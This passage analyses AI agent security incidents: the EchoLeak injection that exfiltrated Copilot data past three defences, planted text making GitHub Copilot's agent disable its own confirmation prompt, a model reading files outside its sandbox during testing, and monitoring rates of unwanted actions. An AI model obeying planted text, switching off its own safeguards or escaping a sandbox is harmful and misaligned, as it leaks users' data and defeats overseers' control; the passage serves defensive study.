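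EchoLeak is the clearest example of a whole stack of defences failing. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed this flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. An outsider could plant text in an email. If Copilot later read it while answering an unrelated question, it could send internal data out without the user clicking on anything.

Copilot had a classifier to detect injections, a filter for outside links, and a browser rule that limited which sites a page could contact. Researchers got past all three. The browser rule depended on a list of approved sites, but some of those sites could pass data to others. Singh and Srinivasa's mediator failed in a similar way, because an approved route carried the secret past the sandbox.

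Researchers limited the damage from EchoLeak by finding the flaw first and reporting it privately; none of the defensive layers did. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't need to install anything, and the company said it knew of no affected customers. The case shows that three different defences can fail together, but we can't tell from it how many cruder attacks they had already stopped.

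In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described a flaw in GitHub Copilot's coding agent, which normally asked the user before running a command. According to Kashyap and colleagues, text planted in a source file or bug report could make the agent turn off this confirmation by editing a settings file. The agent could then run the attacker's command without asking. The safeguard failed without any careless approval by a user, because the agent had permission to edit the setting that controlled it. Microsoft released a fix in the same month.

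Kashyap and colleagues use this case to argue for enforcement in the kernel, since the attacker's command would still be subject to a policy that the agent can't change. But their own rules would offer only partial protection, because the settings file is in the project folder, where the agent may edit freely, and new programs can start without waiting for approval. The defence would intervene only if the command then tried something riskier, such as sending data out or changing files elsewhere. Protecting the settings file from the agent would stop the attack earlier.

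In 2026, an outside partner observed Claude Mythos 5.1 exploiting a vulnerability to read files outside its sandbox, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. The card describes this as the model's own behaviour during a test, not the result of planted text, but an agent hijacked by such text would have the same abilities. A builder who uses a sandbox to contain a hijacked agent is relying on the agent not to find a way out, which becomes less safe as models get better at finding vulnerabilities.

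According to the same card, Anthropic's monitoring found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored completions. Most incident reports give no such rate. The company says these actions were attempts to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of the model's own. At that rate, a million completions could still contain up to 100 such actions, plus any that the monitor missed.
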